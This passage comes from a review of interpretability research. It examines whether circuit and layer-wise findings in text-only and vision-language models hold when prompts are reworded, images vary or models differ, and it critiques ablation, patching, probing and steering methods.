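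The grouping was less successful within a task. It separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in both directions, but only four of these pairs then had circuits that clearly worked on different variants, compared with two under a random split. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than a random split.

In the within-task tests, Rai and colleagues also set the number of groups to the number of variants they had written, but the right number is unknown for a log of real questions. The method also depends on accurate edge scores, and the paper does not resolve how to assign a new prompt to a group or describe a group whose members have nothing obvious in common.

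Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use a different method to avoid averaging. They find a circuit for each prompt and keep only the components that appear in at least a chosen share of these circuits. A 90% cutoff, for example, would exclude a component that appeared in the circuits for only half the wordings.

### Templates and subject–verb agreement

Wu, Tonin and Cevher studied templates more directly in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), again in text-only models. In one of their tasks, subject–verb agreement, the model should prefer a singular verb after "The book on the table" and a plural one after "The books on the table". They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in several templates, choosing a circuit size at which the average score was close to the full model's.

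In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Rai and colleagues found far more overlap, even for their failed pairs. The method may explain part of the difference, since a circuit from one prompt is noisier than one averaged over 600. But noise can't explain all of it, because it would also have reduced the overlap within each group. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits differed between templates for two other tasks and in a second small model, Pythia-160M.

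They distinguish the effect of templates from two other kinds of variation. A circuit can change when researchers draw new prompts from the same templates, but a better way of scoring edges reduced this variation. Faithfulness can also vary greatly from prompt to prompt, which they consider mostly harmless. They found no comparable remedy for the effect of templates. In models trained to have few nonzero weights, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but for one task, the overlap with circuits for entirely different tasks rose to a similar level. The extra overlap may just mean that a smaller network has to use the same parts for more purposes.

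This evidence seems too weak to support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is effectively unlimited. The number of different circuits the templates activate matters more, and in subject–verb agreement there were only two clear groups. A few circuits might cover a very large number of templates, but researchers would have to establish this for each task. Assuming it can lead to serious errors. In one case, Wu and colleagues took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one prompt and applied the same intervention to another, where it made the model favour singular verbs.

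Rewording can also change what happens at a particular layer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.2-3B, a text-only model asked to count repeated tokens under five phrasings of the instruction. The model answered 14 under the original phrasing, 8 under two others and the correct count, 10, under the remaining two.

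The researchers used the logit lens to find which number was leading at the input to layer 26. Under the original phrasing, it was the correct answer, 10, but the model still answered 14. Under one of the phrasings that led to a correct answer, 8 was leading at that point and 10 took the lead later. A claim that the model has settled on its answer before layer 26 would therefore be true for three of these phrasings and false for two.

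### A circuit that survived

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported a much more favourable result in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small for the sentences about Mary and John. According to the usual account, the circuit finds all the names, removes any that appear twice and outputs the one that remains.

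They then wrote prompts that should defeat this procedure. Inserting "Mary was happy" before the last sentence makes both names appear twice, so removing the repeated names leaves no answer. Another version mentions Mary a third time. GPT-2 small still scored the right name higher than the wrong one, although by a smaller margin. The table shows these margins.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit for that prompt |
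|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit's margin in favor of the right name was much larger than the full model's. Nainani and colleagues define faithfulness as the circuit's margin divided by the model's, so the circuit's score rose from 0.895 to 1.285 and then to 2.586.

They traced this to the ablation. Some attention heads in the circuit detect repeated names. In the full model, these heads receive information about both the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary". But the original circuit includes only the connections from the second "John", and the test disables all the others. The ablation therefore leaves the heads able to detect only the repeated "John", so the circuit suppresses the wrong answer every time.

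Nainani and colleagues looked for a new circuit for each kind of prompt to learn how the full model handles it. The new circuits kept all 26 components and 110 connections of the original and added only 10 or 20 connections, which carried the repeated mentions of "Mary" into the same heads. Their faithfulness was about 0.77 and 0.78.

This result is compatible with the failures that Rai and colleagues found, partly because the two studies measured different things. Nainani and colleagues let the circuit gain connections and measured how much of the original remained. Rai and colleagues kept each circuit fixed and measured how well it worked on other prompts. The original circuit's score of 2.586 is also a failure by that second measure, since a circuit that modeled GPT-2 small well should have become less certain. Rai and colleagues' test would have missed this failure because it counts only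 scores that are too low. Some of their 43 successful pairs may therefore include circuits that score too high.

One of Rai and colleagues' variants, which adds a sentence about Mary talking on the phone, closely resembles the prompts with "Mary" twice. In GPT-2 small, the circuit from the ordinary prompts transferred to this variant, scoring 0.61 against 0.56 for the variant's own circuit. The variant's circuit did not transfer to the ordinary prompts, where it scored 0.55 against 0.73 for their own circuit. But when the researchers ablated each edge directly instead of using their usual approximation, both circuits transferred, with scores between 0.92 and 0.95. The studies therefore largely agree on the prompts where they are most comparable, and the one failed transfer depends on how the edges are measured.

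Whether two circuits count as the same also depends on the similarity threshold. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compared the edge scores of Gemma-2-2B, a text-only model, on 64 kinds of addition problem of the form "a + b =" that differed only in how many digits each number had. With a required correlation of 0.4, all 64 belonged to one family. At 0.6, they split into about five families, which separated, for example, problems with a longer first number from those with a longer second number. A model can use a common core of components for a task and still process two versions of it differently, even when the template stays the same.

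### When the ablation causes the failure

The choice of ablation was already a known problem in 2024. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined the same circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. The researchers who found the circuit had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name when they replaced the output of every component outside it with that component's average output over other prompts.

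Miller and colleagues changed one detail of this test at a time. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score. The score fell when they used activations from a single other prompt instead of an average, and also when they stopped distinguishing between positions in the sentence. The version that best matched the original description of the circuit gave a median well over 100%. Averaging the preferences before calculating the percentage gave a lower result than averaging the percentages of individual prompts.

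These choices partly determine what the circuit has to do, in addition to adding noise. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny model in which one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing the edge's activation with zeros destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. If the replacement comes from another prompt of the same length, the positions stay the same and the circuit doesn't need the edge.

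They also found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues later attributed such extremes mostly to the denominator, which is close to zero when the full model rates one answer only slightly above another. A small gap between the model and the circuit then becomes a very large percentage.

A drop in faithfulness after rewording is therefore weak evidence on its own. The comparison should use the same ablation for both wordings, and the denominator of the faithfulness score should not be close to zero for either. The original circuit should also score well on the prompts used to find it. When Rai and colleagues used the cruder scoring method, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3 on those prompts, so their failures to transfer are little evidence about the model.

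### Rewording inside multimodal models

Few studies have examined how rewording affects processing inside multimodal models, and more have looked only at the answers. *PARC* (2025) found that simple rephrasing, such as replacing a question with an instruction, disrupted models less than changes that altered the expected answer, but wordy rephrasing was among the most disruptive changes to the text. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that how often a paraphrase reversed a medical model's answer differed by a factor of 11 between models on the same test. Answers alone can't show whether a model's internal processing changed. A model may process a reworded prompt differently and still give the same answer, or its answer may change because of a small shift near the end of processing.

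*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines the internals of MedGemma-4B, a medical model that answers questions about chest X-rays. Rewording the question changed the model's answer in only 0.16% of pairs in a standard test set. That was too few to study, so the researchers collected pairs for which the model clearly answered yes to one wording and no to the other, then used activation patching to look for the cause. This selection is the reverse of Yu and Lee's filter, which kept only the expected answers. Studying these pairs can help explain reversals, but it leaves out the far more common case in which the answer stays the same.

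Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They asked whether visual information reaches the last token directly from the image tokens or through the question tokens. They used activation patching between two pictures with the same question, replacing the vectors of the image tokens, the question tokens or the last token for one picture with those for the other. If replacing the question tokens' vectors changes the answer to the one that fits the other picture, the visual information has passed through the question tokens.

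In Qwen3-VL-4B, object recognition used the direct route. When Salazar and colleagues copied in the question tokens at every layer, the answers still followed the image tokens in 100% of cases with simple coloured shapes and 97% with photographs. For questions about where one object was relative to another, the answers followed the question tokens in 98% of cases with shapes and 91% with photographs. The main route for each task stayed the same when Salazar and colleagues reworded each task's question in four ways.

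Changing the answer format by listing the possible answers in the prompt did shift object recognition towards the route through the question tokens, though accuracy hardly changed. The list may give the question tokens something to match against the image. If this extends to documents, asking whether the reading on an electricity bill is "estimated or actual" could trigger a different route from asking what kind of reading it is.

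The stable routes may be compatible with the large drop that Yu and Lee found after changing one verb. A constant shift caused by the wording can ruin the accuracy of a probe trained on the old wording, but it makes no difference in a patching experiment, because both runs contain the same question. Rewording could therefore change how the model encodes the image's content without changing the route by which that content reaches the answer. Salazar and colleagues used only four paraphrases per task, mostly one-word answers, and picture pairs that the model answered correctly, so their result may not extend to the vague questions people often type.

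### What should carry over from text-only models

A study that averages over wordings can make two mechanisms look like one, whether it scores edges or layers. This follows from the arithmetic of averaging, so it also applies to multimodal models without further assumptions.

There is direct evidence that the warning about ablation also carries over. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route with attention knockout, the models switched to the route through the question tokens and kept their performance. A researcher who relied on the knockout alone might conclude that object recognition never needed the direct route, although the models normally use it.

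The template dependence seen in text-only studies should affect only some findings about multimodal models. In models that place the image before the question, rewording the question does not affect findings about what the image tokens contain. It can affect the question tokens and the last token, which pass through the same kind of layers as the prompts in the text-only studies. Findings about how these tokens gather or use visual information therefore need testing with other wordings.

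The text-only failure rates should not carry over to images, because they depend heavily on which variants the researchers chose, and because the model may handle an image with different components from those it uses for text. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared the circuits used for the same tasks presented as text and as images. According to Rai and colleagues' summary, the circuits are largely separate but do similar work. So if a text circuit survives a paraphrase, that is only indirect evidence about the circuit that handles the same question about a photograph.

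## Do the findings hold when the images change?

Replacing the image, unlike rewording a question that follows it, changes the image tokens and everything the model computes from them. A finding can therefore hold for every wording tested and still fail on other images.

A narrow set of pictures, such as ordinary photographs of dogs, can mislead in three ways. If the pictures all show one category, the model may process that category in layers it doesn't use for anything else. If every picture shows a single object in the centre, the model never has to search for something or compare two things. And if the pictures are typical, the model may answer from what it learned about such objects in training, without using the picture.

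### Objects, styles, emotions and ideas

*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different kinds of visual concept depend on different layers. It uses activation steering, which adds a vector representing a concept to the model's activations. If the concept then appears in the model's answer, the added vector caused it.

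To make the vector for "fish", they take $N = 100$ pairs of pictures, where $x_i^+$ shows a fish and $x_i^-$ does not. They record the last token's vector $h^\ell$ at layer $\ell$ for each picture and average the differences:

$$v^\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^\ell(x_i^+) - h^\ell(x_i^-)\right)$$

They then show the model a picture without the concept, add $v^\ell$ at that layer and let the model write a description. Given a picture of fruit on a table, for example, the steered model described a glass containing what appeared to be a fish. They repeat this for every layer. The peak layer for a picture is the one that produces the description closest in meaning to the concept, as measured by a separate model that compares texts.

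The table summarises the results for Gemma 3, a family of openly available models, in its versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters.

| Kind of concept | Comparison picture | Prompt | Peak layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity, such as a cat | The same picture with the object edited out | "Describe the image concisely." | Two clusters, in the middle and at the end |
| Visual style, such as oil painting | The same scene in its original style | "Describe the style of the image." | Spread across the network |
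| Emotion, such as disgust | A different picture, conveying contentment | "Describe the emotional atmosphere of the image." | Middle |
| Abstract concept, such as peace | A different picture, conveying the opposite | "Describe the deep meaning of the image." | Late |

The two sizes of Gemma 3 showed similar patterns, but models from the Qwen and LLaVA families showed different ones. A researcher who studied only emotions in Gemma 3 would identify the middle layers and could miss the late layers, where steering works best for abstract concepts.

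Even entities differ in how they respond to steering. Deng and colleagues compared objects that peaked at layer 19 with objects that peaked at layer 33. In one group, the effect of steering was strong in the middle layers and then faded, while in the other it stayed high until the end. Neither the objects' names nor their concept vectors separated the two groups. A study of a single animal might therefore capture only one of these patterns, and the kind of object doesn't obviously predict which one.

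The table also shows that the prompt and the comparison picture change along with the kind of concept, which makes the differences between categories hard to interpret. Editing a cat out of a photograph leaves most of the picture unchanged, whereas pictures of a battlefield and a dove have almost nothing in common. Asking for a "deep meaning" may also lead the model to give a different sort of answer than asking for a concise description. Using one prompt for all four categories would show how much of the difference is due to the wording of the prompt.

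The late peak for abstract concepts is also based on a weak effect. Even at the best layer, steering produced the abstract concept in only 16–36% of descriptions, depending on the model, compared with 56–90% for emotions.

Deng and colleagues also conclude that models encode entities in a few layers but spread abstract concepts across the network. Only one of their three measures of a layer's effect supports this contrast. They calculated the spread with an index that is near 0 if one layer has all the effect and 1 if every layer has the same effect. When they measured the effect by counting the descriptions that contained the concept, the index averaged 0.07 for entities and 0.43 for abstract concepts. The two averages were nearly the same when they used similarity in meaning (0.02 and 0.04), which they also used to find the peak layers, or the change in the concept word's own score (0.93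 and 0.94).

### Small objects away from the centre

*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well 21 multimodal models perform when an object is moved, shrunk, turned or placed against a new background. Its benchmark, V2R-Bench, generates these pictures automatically. In the simplest tasks, a model has to identify an object from 90 classes or an arrow's direction from eight options.

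Most models did badly. When the position varied, GPT-4o named 31.5% of the objects correctly, the highest score, and Qwen2-VL-7B named 5.9%. Models tended to do slightly better near the edges than in the middle, the opposite of what Fan and colleagues expected. Qwen2-VL, for example, got 44.1% of arrows right near the edges and 39.4% in the middle. Some orientations caused far more errors than others, and changing the background could change the answer.

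Object size had a clearer effect. In LLaVA, accuracy fell as the object shrank and was lowest when the object covered about a hundredth of the picture, which is about six of the 576 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5. The word "estimated" on a photographed electricity bill would usually cover much less of the picture.

V2R-Bench also scores each model's robustness, but this score is not very informative for a model that is nearly always wrong, because its answers can hardly get worse. Phi-3-Vision scored 96.8 out of 100 for robustness to changes in position while naming 1.5% of the objects correctly, close to the 1.1% expected from guessing.

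These results measure behaviour, so they don't show which layer causes the errors. The model could lose information about a small object in the vision encoder, on the way to the last token, or just before it answers. Even when the model answers correctly for both an object in the corner and one in the centre, it may have used different layers for each. The results are still useful for choosing images. If accuracy depends this much on size and position, a layer-wise finding from large, centred objects has been tested only on the easiest cases.

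When a dog fills the frame, the model could do well by pooling all the image tokens. On a bill, it has to find the few tokens among hundreds that show the latest reading, and perhaps compare that reading with a second one elsewhere on the page. A study that uses images of centred dogs can't show which layers do this. In patching experiments by Salazar and colleagues, information reached the last token by a different route for questions about relative position than for object recognition, which suggests that comparing things works differently from recognising them.

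Fan and colleagues examined one point inside the models, the projector, by training linear probes on the visual vectors before and after it. In LLaVA-1.5, probe accuracy fell from 82.6% to 11.7% for arrows and from 44.2% to 3.2% for objects. They conclude that the projector irrecoverably loses information.

The model's own answers make this hard to accept. All of LLaVA-1.5's visual information comes through the projector, yet it gave the right direction for 39.9% of arrows when their position varied. (Another part of the paper gives 15% for the middle of the picture and 18% for the edges, but even these figures are higher than the probe's.) If the pictures were comparable, the direction information must have survived in a form the linear probe couldn't read. The loss isn't universal either, since in Qwen2-VL the probe's accuracy on objects rose from 44.6% to 65.9% after the projector.

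### When the model already knows the answer

In another V2R-Bench task, Fan and colleagues replaced letters in familiar text, so that a picture might read "pub:l:c priva7e". Models tended to report the familiar words, "public private", instead of the characters shown.

This tendency is hard to detect with an ordinary picture, because the model gives the same answer whether it relies on the image or on prior knowledge. If a researcher asks how many legs a photographed horse has and finds the layer at which "four" becomes readable, the "four" may come from the picture or from what the model learned about horses in training.

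In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities with WhatIfVis, a set of 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge about colour, number, size, weight or surroundings. One shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert. Some of the colour and size pictures come from *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), whose realistic pictures contradict well-known facts about objects, such as that strawberries are red and larger than flies.

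Li and colleagues asked each question twice, once telling the model to consider only the image and once telling it to ignore the image. Their measure, pair accuracy, is the share of pictures for which the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that preferred the same answer both times would score 0%.

Six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families averaged 14.7% when a picture showed an odd fact and 43.4% when a sentence stated it instead. Almost all of this gap came from the instruction to use the evidence, which the models followed for 73.9% of the sentences but only 45.7% of the pictures. They were about equally good at ignoring pictures and sentences.

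The averages also depended heavily on what the pictures were about. Pair accuracy was 32.8% for colour, 2.8% for counting and 0.5% for weight. A researcher who used only oddly coloured objects would rate these models much higher than one who used animals with extra legs.

The image tokens still contained information about the extra legs. Li and colleagues trained an image generator to redraw pictures from a model's image tokens after the last layer. They trained it only on ordinary photographs so that it wouldn't learn to draw strange animals by itself. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the unusual number in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B, even though all three models had answered almost none of the questions about these animals correctly.

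This is good evidence that the encoder and the projector preserve the number of legs. It doesn't show that the number reached the last token, where the model forms its answer, and no later layer uses the image tokens that the last layer outputs. The generator also has its own six-layer network for interpreting the tokens, so it may have extracted information that the language model can't easily use.

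When Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one of the same models, wrongly gave the familiar number, Zhou and colleagues could still read the correct count from the last token about half the time. If the two sets of pictures are similar enough to compare, then in many errors the count doesn't reach the last token, and in many others it does but the model doesn't use it.

Li and colleagues also used activation patching to look for the layers in which the picture and prior knowledge compete. They copied the attention output at the last token from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. The original models followed both instructions too rarely for this, so the researchers first trained them further on 1,136 examples about surroundings, which raised average pair accuracy to 52.7%.

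In all six retrained models, a fairly narrow band of middle to upper layers controlled whether the answer followed the picture. The band's depth varied between models, and the widest, in Qwen3.5-4B, ran from layer 10 to layer 21.

Li and colleagues found these bands of layers in models that had just been trained to switch between the picture and prior knowledge, and that training could have created the switch or moved it. They therefore learned a single direction at those layers and adjusted it in the original models, without any instruction in the prompt. Average pair accuracy rose from 14.7% to 37.7%, whereas adjusting a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. Changing those layers therefore affects the original models, but they may not normally resolve conflicts between the picture and prior knowledge there. Most photographs that people send don't conflict with prior knowledge, and it is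 unclear what these layers contribute when the two agree.

### Noise and matched pictures

A wrong answer about an altered picture may also mean that the model can't handle the question at all. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) pairs every altered picture with its original to check that the model can answer the question when nothing in the picture is odd.

Activation patching needs a comparison image, and how researchers make it can change which layers seem to matter. Earlier work on BLIP, an older model that answers questions about pictures, added Gaussian noise (random numbers) to the vectors that represent the image, then restored the clean vectors. The noise produces inputs unlike any in the model's training data, so restoring a layer might help because that layer carries the relevant content, or only because it makes the input look normal again.

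*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the noise with a second picture that differs from the first in one respect. Its method, NOTICE, might pair a puppy lying on grass with a goat lying on grass and ask the model to choose between "puppy" and "goat". The researchers then patch vectors from the puppy run into the goat run and measure how much the probability of "puppy" rises.

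In tests on BLIP and LLaVA-1.5, only the last feed-forward layers had a marked effect with noise, while the early and middle layers had one with matched pictures. Changing only the comparison picture changed which layers appeared to matter.

Golovanevsky and colleagues favour the matched pictures partly because many earlier studies also found the middle layers important. This is weak evidence, because those studies were mostly of text-only models and can't settle what a model does with images. Their stronger evidence is that a second kind of pair gave very similar results. They made these pairs by using an image generator to repaint part of the original picture, for instance to put a man who was sitting on sand onto a chair.

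Matched pictures also have problems. The puppy and the goat come from different photographs, so their backgrounds differ too. The image generator sometimes added extra fingers to a hand. The analysis of BLIP also covered only the questions it got right. On the set with the puppy and the goat, BLIP gave the exact answer to only 16.1% of the questions, so the results there don't cover the rest.

Golovanevsky and colleagues also used two other sets of pictures, one of objects in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings, and one of facial expressions. Some attention heads had large effects on all three sets, which suggests that at least part of a finding can transfer. In LLaVA-1.5, though, the heads that mattered for both images and text mostly reduced attention to uninformative patches that would otherwise have received a lot of it. This is useful for almost any picture, which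 may explain why these heads mattered in all three sets.

One attention head in BLIP was important on all three image sets, but its function differed between them. It directed attention away from the thing named in the text for objects and buildings, but away from uninformative patches for faces. A researcher who tested only the head's importance would have concluded that the finding transferred.

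Using a blank picture instead of noise can change an intervention's measured effect. Deng and colleagues injected entity vectors while the model processed a natural scene, a plain white picture or pure noise. The white picture produced the largest rise in the concept word's score, but the model mentioned the concept least often with that picture, more often with noise and most often with a natural scene. The same intervention at the same layer can therefore look strong or weak depending on the picture and on whether the researcher measures scores or answers.

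### Classes the projector had not seen

Some findings carry over to new kinds of object. In *Prompt the Unseen*, Jung, Yu and Shim (2025) connected an existing vision encoder to an existing language model and trained only the projector between them. They trained on 1,780 object classes and held back 1,246 others. In the test, the model received an image and the coordinates of a box, and chose the name of the object in the box from four options.

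In the main version, accuracy was 84.2% on classes from the training set and 74.2% on held-out classes. On classes it hadn't seen, the projector kept 79–88% of its accuracy across seven combinations of encoder and language model. Guessing gives 25%, which inflates these ratios. Counting only accuracy above chance, the projector kept 69–83%. The main version also scored 68.7% on a separate set of images with a different style of label.

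The variety of classes mattered more than the number of images. When Jung and colleagues halved the training data but kept every class, accuracy hardly fell. It fell more when they removed half of the classes instead.

They also compared the language model's 28 layers. In each layer, they found the parts of the feed-forward network that responded most strongly to a picture and checked whether those parts favoured the name of the object. Up to about layer 15, these parts favoured the name only slightly more often than randomly chosen parts did, and after that the difference grew. The curves had nearly the same shape for training classes and for the hundreds of classes held back from training the projector, so this layer-wise pattern transferred to new classes.

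Those classes, which included boats, beaches and clocks, were new only to the projector. The training data for the encoder and the language model almost certainly included them. Every class was also something one can draw a box around, and the prompt always had the same format. The result therefore supports applying a finding about dogs to clocks, but not to the mood of a photograph or the reasons a bill is high. The curves are also averages, so they could hide two groups of objects with different peak layers, like those Deng and colleagues found.

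## Do the stages stay in the same layers across tasks and models?

The layer-wise pattern that Jung and colleagues found held for hundreds of new object classes, but they measured it in only one language model with one kind of question. A claim such as "the model combines image and text in layers 5–11" is more useful if it also holds for other tasks and models. Four studies have looked for the layers where multimodal models combine image and text, and their answers range from a quarter of the way through the language model to almost the end. This spread comes partly from differences between the models and partly from how each study defines combining.

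### Four ways to look for the join

Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, run each question twice, with the picture and without it. At every layer they measure the cosine distance between the last token's two vectors, which is zero if the vectors point in the same direction. They then separate the questions for which removing the picture changes the model's answer from those for which it doesn't, and compare the average distances $\bar d_\ell$ of the two groups at each layer $\ell$:

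$$G_\ell = \bar d_\ell^{\;\text{answer changes}} - \bar d_\ell^{\;\text{answer stays}}$$

$G_\ell$ is usually close to zero in the early layers and then grows. Long and colleagues call the layer where this growth begins the visual integration point and choose it by eye from the curves. They tested ten models on six benchmarks of yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The visual integration point was layer 9 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

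Every model had such a point, but its depth is more informative than its existence. Two different answers require two different vectors at the last layer, so a gap between the groups has to open at some layer.

In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) intervene on running models in two ways. Attention knockout prevents the text tokens from attending to the image tokens in chosen layers. Layer skipping does this too, but it also freezes the image tokens by copying their vectors unchanged from the start of the chosen range to its end. They average performance over six benchmarks and rescale it so that 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model with no image at any layer. Skipping the first six layers left performance above 0.9. When they moved a window of five skipped layers through the network, the largest drop came around layer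 8 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, masked the image in seven models by setting the vectors of all image tokens to zero at one layer. They tested the models on six sets of questions, some of which involve reading signs or scanned documents. Masking in shallow layers sharply reduced accuracy. Masking after layers 18–20 made little difference, except that in four models, including LLaVA-1.5, masking at one much later layer caused a second drop. Song and colleagues call this late use of the image before answering a "review".

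*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) is a study of PaliGemma-3B, a small model whose language model has 18 layers. Most of the experiments use a single prompt, "How many objects are in the image?", with 100–200 pictures, so the study is closer to a small controlled experiment than to a benchmark test. The researchers conclude that the early layers process the text and that the model retrieves the visual information in layers near the end.

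| Study | Models and tasks | Measure | Layers (fraction of depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Ten models; six yes/no or multiple-choice benchmarks | Where the image's effect on the last token starts to depend on whether it changes the answer | LLaVA-1.5: 9 of 32 (28%); Gemma-3-4B: 20 of 34 (59%); Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 18 of 28 (64%) |
| Palacios and colleagues | Three of their seven models; six general benchmarks | Where skipping five layers for the image does most harm | LLaVA-1.5: 8 of 32 (25%); InternVL2-8B: 12 of 32 (38%); LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B: 16 of 36 (44%) |
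| Song and colleagues | Seven models; six sets of questions, including text in photographs and documents | Where setting the image tokens to zero stops doing harm | After 18–20, which is 56–63% of LLaVA-1.5 and 64–71% of a 28-layer model; second drop at 29 of 32 (91%) in LLaVA-1.5 |
| Shanbhag and colleagues | PaliGemma-3B; mostly one counting question | Where the last token's attention to the image peaks | 16 of 18 (89%) |

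Some of these studies number layers from zero, so a difference of one layer between them has no significance.

### How one mechanism can give several answers

The results for early layers seem to contradict each other. Yu and Lee say that layers 1–4 of LLaVA-1.5 ground the image. Palacios and colleagues say that early layers process image and text separately, and Song and colleagues find that hiding the image does the most harm in early layers.

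A simple model shows how much of this can come from the methods. Suppose a model has ten layers, its last token reads the image tokens only at layer 6, and the image tokens need no processing before then. Three measurements would give these results:

| Measurement | Layers 1–5 | Layer 6 | Layers 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the image tokens to zero from this layer onwards | Answer lost | Answer lost | No effect |
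| Block the last token from reading the image at this layer only | No effect | Answer lost | No effect |
| Compare the last token's vectors with and without the image | No difference | Difference appears | Difference remains |

Masking the picture in layers 1–5 does great harm even though those layers do nothing with it, because the information is lost before the model reaches the layer that needs it. This probably explains the sharp early drops that Song and colleagues found. They describe each layer as passing its vectors on to the next, so a picture masked at layer 3 is also missing at layer 8, where skipping does the most harm in LLaVA-1.5. By contrast, when Palacios and colleagues skip the first six layers, the original image vectors are still available afterwards.

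Song and colleagues infer that fusion is strongest at the shallow layers where masking does most damage, but this doesn't follow. If $A_\ell$ is the accuracy after masking from layer $\ell$ onwards, the contribution of layer $\ell$ alone shows up in the difference

$$A_{\ell+1} - A_\ell$$

because masking from layer $\ell+1$ lets layer $\ell$ read the picture and masking from layer $\ell$ does not. In the ten-layer example this difference is large only at layer 6. The layers to look for are therefore those where accuracy recovers, and in Song and colleagues' data the recovery is mostly complete by layers 18–20. Palacios and colleagues approached the question from the other side. Skipping the first six layers did little harm, but skipping roughly the first half of the network reduced performance to that of a model without the image. Together, the two studies suggest that LLaVA-1.5 does most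 of its necessary reading of the image between about layer 6 and the middle of the network.

Yu and Lee's result also fits. Their probes could identify a dog's breed from the last token in layers 1–4, so some visual information had reached it by then. Blocking this early transfer may have little effect because the same information can reach the text tokens again a few layers later.

However, the probe result conflicts with Palacios and colleagues' summary that early layers process only one modality at a time. Their experiments support a separate early phase more clearly in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B than in LLaVA-1.5. In layers 6–12 of the OneVision model, blocking the flow of information from image to text did not hurt performance, but also freezing the image tokens hurt it a lot. Evidently, the image tokens were still undergoing processing that the text tokens depended on later. In LLaVA-1.5,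 both interventions began to hurt performance at about the same depth.

The word "integration" causes a similar confusion about Qwen2.5-VL. Long and colleagues place its start around layers 18–20, while Song and colleagues consider fusion largely complete by then. Both can be right if visual information moves first into the question tokens and then to the last token, as Salazar and colleagues found for spatial questions in a related model. Masking the image would stop mattering once the question tokens held what the model needs, and the integration point would come later, when the last token began to reflect that information.

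Song and colleagues also made Qwen2.5-VL answer directly from intermediate layers, and accuracy was almost zero before layer 18. They take this as evidence that the model has not yet fused the image with the text at that point. But like the logit lens, this test detects an answer only if it is already in the form the output step uses. On multiple-choice questions, Palacios and colleagues found that a linear probe on LLaVA-1.5 roughly matched the full model's accuracy from around layer 14, while the logit lens improved only later. A model's intermediate layers can therefore contain the answer several layers before the model could output it.

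### Disagreements that remain

The findings on late review in LLaVA-1.5 are harder to reconcile. Palacios and colleagues found that skipping a window of layers near the end of the model did not affect performance, whereas Song and colleagues found that performance dropped when they masked the image at layer 29. The two sets of benchmarks differ, and Palacios and colleagues' average over six benchmarks could hide an effect on document reading. But the studies have two datasets in common, and Song and colleagues report the same general trend across their datasets.

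The review is also hard to explain. If masking persists into later layers, masking at layer 25 also removes the image from layer 29 and should do at least as much harm as masking at layer 29. If the image vectors instead return after the masked layer, a drop at layer 29 alone makes sense, but then the early drops contradict the skipping results.

A third possibility is that the zeros themselves cause the damage. A vector of zeros is unlike anything layer 29 received in training. After masking at layer 25, the next four layers can write new content into those positions, so layer 29 may receive something less unusual.

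Song and colleagues have separate evidence for the review. In LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Next, the attention pattern gradually becomes more like the last layer's, then diverges from it at layer 29. But attention to the image is weak evidence that the model uses it. For 1,000 questions about text in photographs, they marked the part of each picture that held the answer. LLaVA-1.5's attention to that part tended to rise with depth, even through layers where masking the image made little difference. A better test would be to block attention from the text to the image at layer 29 alone, on the same questions.

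The evidence for late retrieval in PaliGemma is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. It depends partly on the last token's average attention to each image token, which rose near the end but stayed well below its average for each text token. But PaliGemma has 1,024 image tokens at the resolution the paper describes, so an average of 0.0005 per token would add up to about half of all attention. The reported peak of 0.0013 would add up to 133%, which is impossible, so the averages can't be simple means over 1,024 tokens.

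Shanbhag and colleagues also used activation patching, copying the image tokens' vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. This barely changed the output probabilities, which had a divergence of 0.20 from the originals. Copying the text tokens' vectors instead gave a divergence of 34.23. They conclude that the image tokens hardly change through the network.

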